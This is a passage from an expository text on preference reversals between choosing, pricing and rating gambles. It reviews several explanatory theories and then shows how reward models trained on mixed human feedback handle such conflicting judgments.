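The H bet has the larger sum and the L bet has the larger product, so the theory reproduces the students' reversal without changing how they see a .94 chance or a $3 prize. A high probability counts in full in a sum even if the prize is tiny, but its effect in a product shrinks with the prize.

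The shapes of the data suggested these rules. When the researchers plotted mean ratings against the prize, with one line for each probability, the lines were nearly parallel. A given increase in the probability of winning raised the rating by about the same amount whatever the prize, as it would if people added the two attributes. The lines for prices fanned out, as they would if people multiplied them. Nearly all of the individual graphs showed effects of both probability and prize, so the parallel lines are unlikely to have come from averaging people who looked only at the probability with people who looked only at the prize.

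With 22 estimated parameters, the theory left at most 1.4% of the variance unexplained in each of the four sets of 36 means. It also extended to bets with possible losses, which contingent weighting did not yet cover. In a second experiment, students considered two bets, each with a possible loss of $5.40. The first offered an 80% chance of winning $5.40, and the second a 40% chance of winning $56.70. Most raters (59%) rated the first bet higher, while most pricers (66%) priced the second higher.

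A product becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale, since $\log(su) = \log s + \log u$. Change-of-process theory is therefore a special case of the additive model in the 1988 hierarchy, with price scales equal to the logarithms of the rating scales. Logarithms compress the top of a scale more than the bottom, so a step near the top can be longer than one near the bottom in ratings but shorter in prices. This violates the interlocking condition.

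### The order of steps in ratings and prices

Mellers and colleagues used this disagreement to construct a test that uses only the order of the responses within each mode, so it does not depend on the link functions. They compared two steps in the prize, from $3 to $9.70 and from $17.50 to $56.70, by measuring each against the step in probability from .09 to .29.

| Bets compared | Mean prices | Mean ratings |
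|---|---|---|
| .29 chance of $3 and .09 chance of $9.70 | $0.85 and $0.88 | 23.03 and 20.35 |
| .29 chance of $17.50 and .09 chance of $56.70 | $3.98 and $3.90 | 37.98 and 42.95 |

Prices come first. Students would pay more for a .09 chance of $9.70 than for a .29 chance of $3, so the step from $3 to $9.70 outweighs the step in probability:

$$G(9.70)-G(3) > F(.29)-F(.09).$$

They would pay more for a .29 chance of $17.50 than for a .09 chance of $56.70, so

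$$F(.29)-F(.09) > G(56.70)-G(17.50).$$

Together, these comparisons imply that the lower prize step is longer than the upper one. In the ratings, both comparisons are reversed, so the upper step is longer. Changing the weights cannot reconcile the two modes, because a weight multiplies both prize steps by the same factor.

A similar test compares the steps in probability from .05 to .17 and from .52 to .94. For prices, each is compared with the step in payoff from $3 to $5.40. Students priced a .17 chance of $3 at $0.53 and a .05 chance of $5.40 at $0.35, so the step from .05 to .17 is worth more than the payoff step. They priced a .52 chance of $5.40 at $2.50 and a .94 chance of $3 at $2.03, so the step from .52 to .94 is worth less than the payoff step.

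For ratings, both probability steps can be compared with the payoff step from $3 to $9.70. A .05 chance of $9.70 was rated 16.10 and a .17 chance of $3 was rated 13.80, so the lower step, from .05 to .17, is worth less than the payoff step. A .94 chance of $3 was rated 54.60 and a .52 chance of $9.70 was rated 50.18, so the upper step, from .52 to .94, is worth more. Ratings therefore put the upper step above the lower one, which means the order of the two probability steps also changes with the response mode.

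The first test depends on differences of 3 and 8 cents between mean prices from about 40 people, and the 8-cent difference goes against change-of-process theory as the researchers fitted it. Their estimates give a product of 2.80 for the .09 chance of $56.70 and 2.50 for the .29 chance of $17.50, so the first gamble should have had the higher price. The probability test has larger gaps and is more convincing.

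The result also doesn't depend on a handful of cells. The researchers found similar reversals of order in the version where most of the other bets were rich. They also used a computer program to turn the ratings and the prices into sums, and plotted the resulting scales against each other. Contingent weighting predicts straight lines, but the lines for both probability and money curved in the direction a logarithm would produce.

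The combination of the additive and proportional models, at the bottom of the hierarchy, failed. The additive model could still be kept, with a sum in both modes, if each mode had its own scales for probability and money. This change-of-scale theory can describe the curves as well as change-of-process theory can. Mellers and colleagues object that it makes the logarithmic relation a coincidence, since it would have allowed any other relation. It would also be a coincidence that the link functions make the ratings look like sums and the prices look like products. These are reasons to prefer change-of-process theory, which is simpler, but they don't rule out change-of-scale theory.

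Their third experiment gives a more direct reason. Adding is a poor rule for some bets, because it makes a 90% chance of winning nothing look better than a 10% chance of winning nothing. Students who see such bets might notice this and start multiplying. One group of 49 rated bets with gains and losses, and another group of 60 rated a larger set that also included prizes of zero and close to zero. The researchers graphed each student's ratings and sorted the students by the shape of the graph. The lines were parallel for 67% of the first group and 37% of the second, and fanned out for 21% of the first group and 63% of the second.

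The order of the ratings changed as well. Of the students with parallel lines, 70% rated a .94 chance of $3 above a .17 chance of $56.70, while 66% of those with fanning lines gave the opposite order, as people do when they state prices. So ratings can order gambles much as prices do, which scale compatibility gives no reason to expect. However, sorting people by how their graphs look is a rough method, and the shape of a person's graph is not independent of how they order such a pair.

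The case against contingent weighting is limited in scope. The 1992 test compared ratings with buying prices, while most of the evidence that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had in mind concerned choosing and matching. The test also used group means, and different people gave the ratings and the prices. However, Mellers and colleagues note that the 1988 evidence on ratings and prices could not separate the theories because the experiment did not vary probability and payoff independently.

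### The same people in every mode

A companion study by Mellers and colleagues addresses some of these limits. Its 48 students stated buying and selling prices for the bets, rated them, and said which of two bets they would rather play and how strongly they preferred it. This last task is close to ordinary choice. Among the 55 pairs with matching expected values, the typical response favoured the H bet in 89% for ratings, 60% for preferences, 25% for buying prices and 2% for selling prices.

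Reversals were also common within individuals. For the median student, 36% of the pairs produced a standard reversal between preference and selling price, and 4% produced a nonstandard one. In a second experiment, 24 people played bets for money under an ordinal payoff scheme like the one used in 1990, and the corresponding figures were 22% and 5%.

Sums again described the ratings and products described the prices, but preferences needed a third rule. If preferences were simply the difference between two bets' products, they would be strongly transitive, meaning that when a person prefers $i$ to $j$ and $j$ to $k$, her preference for $i$ over $k$ is at least as strong as the stronger of the other two. About a third of the triples violated this. In one triple, the median preference was 10 points for a .52 chance of $3 over a .05 chance of $31.50, and 22 points for the .05 chance of $31.50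 over a .09 chance of $17.50, but only 12 points for the first bet over the third.

The researchers noticed that violations tended to occur when two of the bets were close on one attribute and far apart on the other. They therefore let the weights depend on the pair:

$$S = J_S\big(u_1^{a}\,s_1^{b} - u_2^{a}\,s_2^{b}\big).$$

$S$ is the strength of preference for the first bet over the second. The exponent $a$ is larger when the two prizes are far apart than when they are close, and $b$ depends on the two probabilities in the same way. This rule predicts violations of strong transitivity in 31% of the triples, and 32% were observed.

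The researchers also tested the theory's central assumption, that the scales for probability and money are the same in every response mode. They fitted all four tasks twice, once with separate scales for each task and once with shared scales. Sharing the scales raised the total unexplained variance across the tasks from 7% to 9% for gains, and from 12% to 18% in a similar experiment with losses. The increase is small for gains but harder to ignore for losses, although the researchers saw no systematic pattern in the errors.

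Buying and selling prices needed a further adjustment. Birnbaum and others had found that sellers put a higher average price on an even chance of $96 or nothing than on an even chance of $42 or $48 ($48.50 against $44.60). Buyers put a lower average price on the first bet than on the second ($32.17 against $40.94). Both groups answered in dollars and all the chances were equal, so neither scale compatibility nor a different weight for probability explains the reversal. On Birnbaum's account, sellers give more weight to the better outcome of a bet and buyers to the worse one. In the companion study, the estimated parameter for this weighting was .63 for sellers and .46 for buyers.

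With these additions, the two theories seem more compatible. For bets that are far apart on both attributes, as most H and L bets are, the fitted exponents for preferences were .20 for utility and .32 for subjective probability. Ranking bets by $u^{.20}s^{.32}$ gives the same order as ranking them by $s\,u^{.63}$. In prices, utility has an exponent of 1, so payoffs count for less in choosing than in pricing, as in contingent weighting. On these estimates, a change of rule separates ratings from prices, but a change of weights accounts for most of the original reversal between choosing and pricing.

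## Response scales and context terms that differ from option to option

Contingent weighting and change-of-process theory both let a bet's value change with the response mode. A modeller can instead keep one value per bet and give up premise 3, that each response mode uses the same link function for every option. If each bet has its own price scale, the bet with the lower value can get the higher price, even though price increases with value on every scale.

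### Pricing each bet between its own outcomes

The psychologists William Goldstein and Hillel Einhorn proposed a theory of this kind, called expression theory, in 1987. In it, a person first judges where the worth of a bet lies between the worth of its worst outcome and the worth of its best. She then names the sum at the same relative position between those two outcomes in money. If $v$ is the value of the bet, $u$ is the utility of money, and the outcomes are $x_0$ (worst) and $x_1$ (best), then

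$$\frac{\text{price}-x_0}{x_1-x_0}=\frac{v-u(x_0)}{u(x_1)-u(x_0)}.$$

Suppose that the utility of a sum of money is its square root, and that a person values a bet at the probability of winning times the utility of the prize.

| | 28/36 chance of $10 | 3/36 chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the bet | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| Value of winning the prize for certain | 3.16 | 10 |
| Relative position of the bet | 78% | 8.3% |
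| Price at that position | $7.78 | $8.33 |

She chooses the H bet, which has almost three times the value of the L bet, but prices the L bet higher. Her values are the same whether she is choosing or pricing. A better chance of winning would raise either bet's value and price, so each bet's scale is increasing. But one unit of value adds $3.16 to the price of the H bet and $10 to the price of the L bet.

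Expression theory therefore assigns each bet one value but is not a single-value model, because the price depends on the prize as well as on the value. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* (1989) gives the theory an axiomatic foundation and presents it as an explanation of how stable, consistent preferences can produce inconsistent responses. The inconsistency arises when people express a preference on a scale, not when they perceive or evaluate the options. If that is right, preference reversals can occur even when people do not construct their preferences.

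The theory accounts well for overpricing. To the person in the table, the H bet is worth $6.05 and the L bet $0.69, so both prices are too high, and the L bet's price is far too high. With square-root utility and a worst outcome of zero, the price is the square root of the product of the prize and the sure sum that is just as good as the bet. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, the average value inferred from people's choices was £6.55 for a 25% chance of £50. The formula then gives a price of £18.10, close to the average stated value of £18.32. For an 80% chance of £12, it gives £9.91, about £1 above the average stated value. This is only a rough check, since it applies a formula for individuals to averages, and a different utility curve would give different prices.

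Choices and prices may not be enough to separate expression theory from contingent weighting. If the utility of $X$ is $X^a$ and people don't distort probabilities, expression theory predicts that they rank bets by $PX^a$ in choice and by $PX$ in pricing. Contingent weighting predicts the same rankings when the prize's exponent is $a$ in choice and 1 in pricing.

### Putting ratings and prices on the same footing

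Ratings provide a better test. In expression theory, a person who rates a bet from 0 to 80 picks the point on that scale that matches the bet's relative position between its own outcomes. Dividing each price by the bet's prize and each rating by 80 should therefore give two sets of relative positions that put the bets in the same order, even if the raw prices and ratings did not.

Mellers and colleagues made this conversion for the mean responses to their 36 bets. Four of the bets show what happened:

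| Bet | Mean price | Position from price | Mean rating | Position from rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .94 chance of $3 | $2.03 | 68% | 55 | 69% |
| .05 chance of $56.70 | $3.12 | 6% | 42 | 53% |
| .29 chance of $3 | $0.85 | 28% | 23 | 29% |
| .09 chance of $56.70 | $3.90 | 7% | 43 | 54% |

The first two rows show the familiar reversal, which the conversion removes because the near-certain $3 now comes out ahead on both measures. In the last two rows, the conversion creates a reversal that was not in the students' responses. They both priced and rated the .09 chance of $56.70 higher than the .29 chance of $3, but after the conversion the .09 chance has the lower position from prices and the higher position from ratings.

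When the researchers plotted the two sets of positions for all 36 bets, the points did not fall on a single curve in either context. The positions from prices depended mainly on the probability of winning, while those from ratings depended on both the probability and the prize. Dividing a price by the prize removes most of the prize's influence, but dividing a rating by 80 removes none of it.

Goldstein and Einhorn described their theory for selling prices, but the test used buying prices on the assumption that the same process applies. This seems minor. A more serious limit is that the test compares prices with ratings, so it leaves open whether expression theory explains the conflict between prices and choices.

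Ratings and choices agree only partly. When Mellers and colleagues asked the same students for both, ratings favoured the H bet in many more of the matched pairs than paired preferences did. This counts against a defender who could otherwise keep the theory for prices and say that raters judge every bet against the best and worst bets in the set, which the experimenters had shown them in advance. Ratings would then be an ordinary increasing function of value and should agree with choices.

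### Which context terms can change an order

Expression theory adjusts each response for the bet's own outcomes. Other models adjust it for the surroundings, such as the other bets in the experiment or the option next to it. Suppose a modeller adds a context term $c$ to the response, so that

$$R_m(x) = f_m(v(x)) + b_m + c_m(x).$$

If options of equal value always get the same context term, the term is a function of value and becomes part of the link function. If the term is also the same at every value, it is a constant offset. Either way, the order of the options stays the same as long as the response still rises with value.

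When context terms differ from option to option, the order of the responses can differ from the order of the values. Suppose two options have equal value but different context terms. The option with the smaller term gets the lower response. If that option is then improved slightly, by too little to offset the difference between the terms, it has the higher value but still gets the lower response.

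The skewed sets of bets in the 1992 experiments had a context effect of the harmless kind, which moved ratings by about 10 points but hardly changed their order. The researchers fitted these ratings with a version of range-frequency theory:

$$R = a\big[\,0.1\,F(v) + 0.9\,G(v)\,\big] + b.$$

$F(v)$ is the bet's rank, expressed as the share of the set that it beats, and $G(v)$ is its relative position between the worst and best bets. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two sets. For example, a bet might lie halfway between the worst and best bets in both sets but beat 80% of the poor set and 20% of the rich one. With the fitted constants, its rating is about 46 in the poor set and 36 in the rich one. Rank accounts for a little under half of this gap and the constants for the rest. Both $F$ and $G$ rise with value, and bets of equal value get the same rating, so the formula cannot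 change the order within a set.

Prices barely moved in that experiment. Mellers and colleagues had suspected this might happen, because people have long experience with prices outside the laboratory. Someone who knows that houses in a neighbourhood cost $250,000 won't easily revise that figure because an experimenter shows her cheaper ones. In their second experiment, however, where the bets included possible losses, ratings were 14 points higher among poor bets than among rich ones, and prices were also higher, by $1.46. The data points deviated from a single curve, but the researchers saw no systematic pattern in the deviations.

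In their third experiment, context changed the order of the options. More people in the second group, whose set included zero and near-zero outcomes, rated as if they were multiplying probability by prize. Multiplying tends to put the .17 chance of $56.70 above the .94 chance of $3.

The researchers reported how the "adders" and the "multipliers" ordered these two bets only for the two groups combined. If the combined percentages held in each group, about 52% of the first group and 40% of the second rated the near-certain $3 higher, while 21% and 45% rated the other bet higher. The more common order would then have differed between the groups even though both used the same response mode. No link function for ratings can produce that difference from fixed values, because the extra bets changed how much a given probability counted at each prize.

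Earlier studies by Mellers and Birnbaum suggest when to expect such changes. When people judged students by two exam scores, skewing the distribution of scores changed the ratings but not their order. When people judged whether university teachers were underpaid or overpaid for their merit, the order did depend on the salaries and merits of the other teachers. Mellers and colleagues explain that exam scores are already comparable, but salary and merit aren't. To compare salary with merit, a person has to judge how high each one is relative to the rest of the set, so the context affects each attribute before the person combines them. Probability and prize are also different dimensions, but skewing the set of bets left the order of the bets largely unchanged, so the rule doesn't fully predict when context will change the order.

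### Seeing the options singly or together

People also usually see two bets at once when choosing but only one when pricing. A participant in the 1971 experiments gave this as his reason for assessing the L bet differently. Seeing the L bet without another bet to compare it with could act as a context term that favours it.

The 1990 study of delayed payments counts against this. People rated and priced the payments one at a time, but only prices often conflicted with choices (52% standard reversals, against 11% reversals of any kind for ratings). People therefore favoured the later, larger payment when they had to answer in dollars, and seeing an option alone wasn't enough to make them do so.

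For bets, the answers that Mellers and colleagues collected from the same students in four modes make a similar case. These are the reversals for the median student, over the 55 pairs with matching expected values:

| H bet ahead in | L bet ahead in | Reversals | Opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (seen singly) | Selling prices (seen singly) | 51% | 2% |
| Preferences (seen in pairs) | Selling prices (seen singly) | 36% | 4% |
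| Preferences (seen in pairs) | Buying prices (seen singly) | 24% | 9% |
| Ratings (seen singly) | Preferences (seen in pairs) | 18% | 4% |

The most frequent conflict is between prices and ratings, even though students saw one bet at a time in both modes. Single viewing also doesn't explain why, compared with paired preferences, prices shift towards the L bet but ratings shift towards the H bet. A context term for seeing a bet alone would have to favour different bets in the two modes, which would make it an option-by-mode interaction.

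Single viewing could still add to the effect, but the drop from 51% to 36% doesn't measure how much, because ratings and preferences also differ in other ways.

### Weights that depend on the comparison

If comparison does matter, a theory has to specify how one option affects the weight of another's attributes. In the contrast-weighting model that Mellers and colleagues fitted to paired preferences, an attribute gets less weight when the two bets are close on it. The researchers suggest that people simplify the task by paying less attention to attributes that hardly distinguish the bets.

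With the scales shared across tasks, the exponent for probability was .11 for a small difference and .32 for a large one. The exponent for prize was .12 or .20. The three bets in one of the triples that violated strong transitivity show the effect:

| First bet | Second bet | Worth of first | Worth of second | Difference | Median preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .52 chance of $3 | .05 chance of $31.50 | 1.058 | 1.002 | .056 | 10 |
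| .05 chance of $31.50 | .09 chance of $17.50 | 1.454 | 1.378 | .076 | 22 |
| .52 chance of $3 | .09 chance of $17.50 | 1.058 | .993 | .065 | 12 |

The .05 chance of $31.50 has a value of 1.002 when compared with one bet and 1.454 when compared with another. Its low probability reduces its value a lot in comparison with a .52 chance but only a little in comparison with a .09 chance. The three differences are in the same order as the students' median preferences. If probability had the larger exponent in every comparison, the second difference would shrink to about .009, and the model would no longer predict the strongest of the three preferences.

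Contrast weighting is a context term that acts on attributes, so in principle it can produce cyclic choices. The fitted version predicted no cycles, and only 2% of the triples of median preferences contained one. The direction of people's preferences therefore came close to a single ranking, even though the strengths did not fit a single scale. The model applies only to pairs, and the researchers needed a separate rule for prices.

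#### Payoffs that stand out

Salience theory extends the idea to bets that people see one at a time. In their review *Salience* (2021), the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer argue that contrast draws people's attention to some payoffs and away from others, and that people overweight what they attend to. Contrast grows as two payoffs move apart. It shrinks when both increase by the same amount, just as a $100 difference is more noticeable between cheap laptops than between expensive ones.

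In a simple version for two independent bets, the contrast in each state of the world is the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum:

| State | Probability | Better bet in that state | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the H bet wins | 71.3% | H bet by $10 | 1 |
| Only the L bet wins | 1.9% | L bet by $100 | 1 |
| Both win | 6.5% | L bet by $90 | 0.82 |
| Neither wins | 20.4% | Neither | 0 |

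With full weight on every state, the L bet is ahead by about $0.56, the difference in expected value. Now suppose that each step down in the ranking of contrasts cuts a state's weight by 30%. The L bet has most of its advantage in the state where both bets win, and that state loses some of its weight. The L bet's total advantage therefore falls from $7.69 to $5.94, while the H bet's stays at $7.13, so the person chooses the H bet.

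When she prices a bet, she compares it with having no bet. Winning stands out and losing doesn't, so losing gets 30% less weight. After the weights are rescaled to add up to one, she prices the H bet at $8.33 and the L bet at $11.49. This is a standard reversal, even though her utility for money is linear. She would also take a sure $8.33 over the L bet, because the chance of getting nothing stands out next to a sure sum. She has therefore overpriced the L bet, which was the most common diagnosis in the 1990 experiment.

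There is separate evidence that contrast between payoffs affects choice. People tend to prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400 when the bets are independent. According to Bordalo and colleagues, they become risk averse when the same draw decides both bets, so that both win in the same 33% of cases and only the second wins in a further 1%. That 1% then has the strongest contrast. Neither bet's probabilities or prizes have changed, so no link function applied to a value that depends on the bet alone can explain the shift.

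Ratings are harder for the theory to explain. People who rate bets also see them one at a time, so the prize of the L bet should stand out for them too, but their ratings favour the H bet even more than their choices do. Bets with only losses raise the same problem. Mellers and colleagues asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of these bets. In 38% of matched pairs, the median student preferred the bet with the larger, less likely loss when both bets were shown together, but would pay more to avoid that bet than the other. The opposite reversal occurred in 2% of pairs. This pattern is consistent with a large loss standing out when a bet is seen alone, but students who rated the same bets one at a time tended to find the likelier, smaller loss more unattractive.

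Salience theory could account for this if raters compare a bet with the other bets on the scale and pricers compare it with nothing, but that assumption would need its own test. For prices, Bordalo and colleagues do predict that reversals should become more frequent if people are first reminded of low payoffs.

They also acknowledge that, in the version with ranked contrasts, a bet's worth jumps when two states swap ranks. Kontek showed in 2016 that some bets then have no sure sum of equal worth, though a theory of prices should be able to give one. Rival theories also differ on the basic question of whether people overweight or underweight the attribute that varies most among the options, and each view has experiments in its favour.

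### Context effects on prices and on choices

If people decide what they would pay by thinking of prices they know, the local context should affect the prices they state less than it affects their choices. This is close to what the 1992 researchers had suspected, and *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* reports 22 studies of it. People choosing between two used cars mostly compare them with each other, but when deciding what to pay for each, they are more likely to think of what similar cars sell for. The prediction applies only when an attribute of the options tracks market prices. For flats, floor area does, but architectural style mostly doesn't.

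In one study, 400 people considered two macarons delivered earlier or three delivered a week later. For some, the earlier delivery was immediate, and for others it was 51 weeks away. Half chose between the two options, and half stated what they would pay for each.

| Response | Three macarons favoured, immediate delivery possible | Three macarons favoured, about a year away |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 43% | 88% |
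| Willingness to pay | 76% | 88% |

Delay had a strong effect on choices and a weak one on prices. The odds of favouring three macarons rose almost tenfold in choice but little more than doubled in willingness to pay. The percentages for a year away are close to the ceiling, but they are the same in both modes, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the difference.

Choice and price conflicted only when the earlier option was immediate. Most people then chose two macarons immediately over three later, but most were willing to pay more for the three. The conflict disappeared when both deliveries were about a year away. A link function and an offset for each response mode can't describe this unless the underlying order of the two options changes with the delay, in which case the order of the prices should have changed too.

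A second study, about home cleaning, had 200 participants. Those asked to choose could also say they were indifferent. Everyone saw both packages, including those asked to state prices. The share choosing the larger, later package rose from 35% to 81% when both dates moved about three months into the future. Almost everyone was willing to pay more for the larger package in both cases, so a context effect had little room to show. But choices and prices again conflicted when the smaller package was available the next day, so seeing options together does not by itself make prices agree with choices.

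Prices are more stable, but that doesn't make them a better measure of what people want. A person who remembers what three macarons usually cost will give a steady answer even if she would rather have two today.

### Extra options as evidence about value

Context can also change how a person ranks options when the options have fixed values but the person can't calculate them exactly. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) derives such changes for choices in which an experimenter adds a third option, called a decoy.

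In one experiment they model, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 (bet A), a 67% chance of $15 (bet B), and a third bet, the decoy. The decoy was sometimes a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than A on both attributes, and sometimes a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than B on both. Adding the decoy drew people towards the bet that beat it. In about 20% of the pairs of choices, people chose whichever bet beat the decoy both times.

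In the model, a person estimates the worth of each bet by combining its probability and prize, with random error. She also judges which bet has the higher probability and which has the larger prize, making fewer mistakes than in her estimates. She then chooses the bet with the highest expected value given everything she has observed.

A simplified case shows why a decoy is informative. Suppose expected values are spread evenly between $0 and $20, and the chooser can't calculate any of them. Her best guess for every bet is $10. If she notices B beats the decoy on both attributes, she knows B is the better of two bets, and the better of two random draws from this range averages $13.33. She has learned nothing comparable about A, so she should choose B. If A is the one that beats the decoy, the same reasoning favours A.

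In the simulations by Howes and colleagues, these reversals disappeared when calculation was free of error, because the comparisons then added nothing. They became more frequent with noisier calculation and less frequent with noisier comparisons. Using both kinds of information also earned more than relying on calculation alone. With three fitted numbers, the model reproduced the experimental rates to within about 1.2 percentage points on average. It also correctly predicted no effect for a decoy with a smaller prize than both other bets. When the researchers fitted the noise only to reversals in the "wrong" direction, the model still predicted which decoys would work but overestimated their effects.

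This is a counterexample to premise 4 that doesn't involve careless answers. Random error changes the typical choice because a sensible person makes up for it with other evidence, which depends on the other options available. Howes and colleagues conclude that such reversals do not show any change in preference. The decoy effect they explain is somewhat fragile, since some attempts to replicate it have failed.

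The model also explains the effects of adding options, not the difference between choosing and pricing. In a choice between an H bet and an L bet, each bet wins one of the two comparisons, and a person who prices a single bet has nothing to compare it with. To explain a standard reversal, the model would need a further reason why people overestimate the L bet when they answer in money.

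## Reward models trained on choices and ratings together

Engineers who train AI systems on human judgments often assume that each option has a single value. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge samples of a system's behaviour, such as two chatbot answers or two clips of a simulated robot. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments by giving each sample a score, or reward. The engineers then either train the system to earn high rewards or have it produce many outputs and keep the one with the highest reward.

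People can compare two samples or rate them one at a time. Comparisons are easy to give but don't show how much better one sample is. Ratings do show this, but raters differ in how they use the scale. Fitting one reward to both kinds of data seems to combine their advantages, and it works if comparisons and ratings put the samples in the same order.

### A likelihood for each kind of feedback

To pool the data, a modeller needs a likelihood for each response mode, which is the probability of the observed judgments given the rewards. For choices, the standard likelihood is the logistic formula used earlier for bets, with reward in place of latent value:

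$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{R(A)-R(B)}{\tau_c}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model.

One can model a rating $y$ as the reward $R(x)$ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The log-likelihood is then $-(y-R(x))^2/2s^2$ plus a term that doesn't involve the reward, so the best-fitting rewards minimise the squared errors. A smaller $s$ gives each rating more influence relative to a choice.

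The other uses ordered cut-points $\psi_1 < \psi_2 < \dots$ between the categories of the scale:

$$P(y=k) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\psi_k-R(x)}{\tau_r}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{\psi_{k-1}-R(x)}{\tau_r}\right).$$

The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. Cut-points can be unevenly spaced, so they can account for raters who give nearly everything a 6 or a 7.

The modeller then looks for the rewards that maximize the product of the likelihoods of all the judgments, which treats the judgments as independent given the rewards. A higher reward makes a high rating more likely under either formula, so the result is a single-value model with a noise parameter for each mode. By the order-preservation proof, this model cannot represent a reversal.

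One example is the toolbox described in *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), which tunes robots to a user's preferences. The user can compare two settings, suggest a better one, or put a setting in an ordered category, and each kind of feedback has its own noise parameter. The researchers set the noise higher for categories than for comparisons because earlier work had found numerical scores less reliable. This is sensible if the modes differ only in noise, but if they conflict, the noise parameters also help determine which mode prevails.

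### Methods tested on simulated feedback

Two later projects combine more types of feedback. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward from comparisons, ratings, demonstrations of good behaviour, and "stops" (moments when a supervisor halts the system). Each type has its own likelihood, and the modeller can fix the noise parameters or infer them. A neural network outputs an average reward and an uncertainty for each action. Using all four types gave the best or nearly the best performance in four of six test environments, although it also used more feedback in total.

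In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model for each of six types of feedback, including ratings and comparisons. They averaged the models' predictions, and in one version gave more weight to models with lower uncertainty. On one simulated running task, the combination matched the best single type, but on a walking task it did no better than the average single type.

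Both projects simulated their feedback from one true reward. Metz and colleagues produced ratings by dividing the range of true returns into ten equal bins, and comparisons from differences in the same reward. Baur and colleagues used a logistic function for comparisons and cut-points for ratings. Ratings and comparisons could therefore disagree only because of noise or the coarseness of the rating scale.

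Baur and colleagues tested what happens when the model is wrong about the noise. In one test, they made the simulated comparisons so random that a one-unit advantage in reward raised the chance of being preferred from 50% to only 50.2%, while the model assumed a figure above 99%. Systems trained on comparisons alone kept 79% of their normal performance in one small grid world and 25% in another. Systems trained on all four types of feedback kept 90% in both.

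This robustness may not extend to reversals, because random errors tend to cancel as data accumulate but a consistent preference for the other option does not. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may contain systematic biases and context-dependent judgments, which they leave to future work.

### Fitting one reward to a reversal

The 1990 gambling study, in which people chose the H bet 74% of the time but priced it higher only 34% of the time, can stand in for two conflicting kinds of feedback. Suppose a modeller has equal numbers of choices and price comparisons, and let $c$ and $p$ be the fitted probabilities that the H bet wins in each mode. The log-likelihood for one choice and one price comparison is, on average,

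$$0.74\ln c + 0.26\ln(1-c) + 0.34\ln p + 0.66\ln(1-p).$$

With one reward per bet, $c$ and $p$ cannot be on opposite sides of one half. If the H bet has the higher reward, $c$ can equal 74%, but the lowest possible value for $p$ is 50%, which the model approaches as the noise in pricing grows without limit. These are the main solutions:

| Fitted model | H bet chosen | H bet priced higher | Log-likelihood |
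|---|---|---|---|
| Separate order for each mode | 74% | 34% | −1.214 |
| One order, taken from choices | 74% | 50% | −1.266 |
| One order, taken from prices | 50% | 34% | −1.334 |
| One order, equal noise in both modes | 54% | 54% | −1.380 |
| Coin tosses in both modes | 50% | 50% | −1.386 |

If the noise parameters are free, the single order that fits best is the one from choices, with pricing modeled as a coin toss. People priced the L bet higher about two thirds of the time, but an engineer who looked only at this fit would conclude that the H bet is better and that people price bets at random. If there were more than 2.3 price comparisons for every choice, the order from prices would fit best, with choices modeled as coin tosses.

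In practice, a reward model covers many options, and treating all responses in one mode as random would lose information. For example, people price a bet higher when its chance of winning goes up, so their prices are informative. The fitted noise parameters will therefore be finite, and they are practically fixed for any one pair of options.

With fixed noise, the log-likelihood has a single peak as the difference in reward varies. Its slope at a difference of zero therefore shows which bet gets the higher reward. With $n_c$ choices and $n_p$ price comparisons, the H bet does if

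$$\frac{0.24\,n_c}{\tau_c} > \frac{0.16\,n_p}{\tau_p}.$$

The numbers 0.24 and 0.16 are the distances of the two shares from one half. If choosing and pricing are equally noisy, the H bet gets the higher reward when there are fewer than 1.5 price comparisons per choice. Its fitted probability is 54% with equal amounts of data and 47% with twice as many price comparisons as choices. If the modeller makes pricing twice as noisy as choosing, the order changes only when there are more than three price comparisons per choice.

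The winner therefore depends on how much data of each kind the engineers bought and on their assumptions about noise. Collecting more data in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the compromise it converges on, so a Bayesian model's posterior would narrow around that compromise.

Averaging separate reward models gives a similar result. On the log-odds scale, the H bet is ahead by 1.05 in a model trained on the choices and behind by 0.66 in a model trained on the prices. The average is a lead of 0.19, or a probability of about 55% for the H bet.

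The conflict is easy to detect if one tests for it. With 100 choices and 100 price comparisons, the data are about 180 times as probable under separate orders for choices and prices as under the best single order.

### Human ratings and comparisons of AI answers

This matters in practice only if people's ratings and comparisons of AI outputs conflict systematically. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports that the two disagree about 60% of the time, which sounds like many reversals. The study used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the answers individually from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them in pairs and could call them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments of each item.

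| Ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| Differed because one mode had a tie | 45.0% |
| Favoured different answers | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement comes from ties. A single reward can produce a tie in one mode and a preference in the other, because rating scales are coarse. Only the last row contains possible reversals, which make up about 34% of the pairs with no tie in either mode.

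That is still a lot of disagreement, but people also disagree with each other within one response mode. Bansal and colleagues measured this by comparing one person's verdict on each pair with the majority verdict of three others. They gave full credit for the same verdict and half credit if only one of the two was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. Ratings matched comparisons about as well as another person's comparison did.

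The two figures aren't strictly equivalent, because verdicts combined from three raters should be steadier than one person's. A modest effect of response mode could therefore be hidden, but the 60% figure isn't evidence of one. The conflicting pairs also tended to be ones whose answers people considered close in quality, as we would expect if the conflicts were noise.

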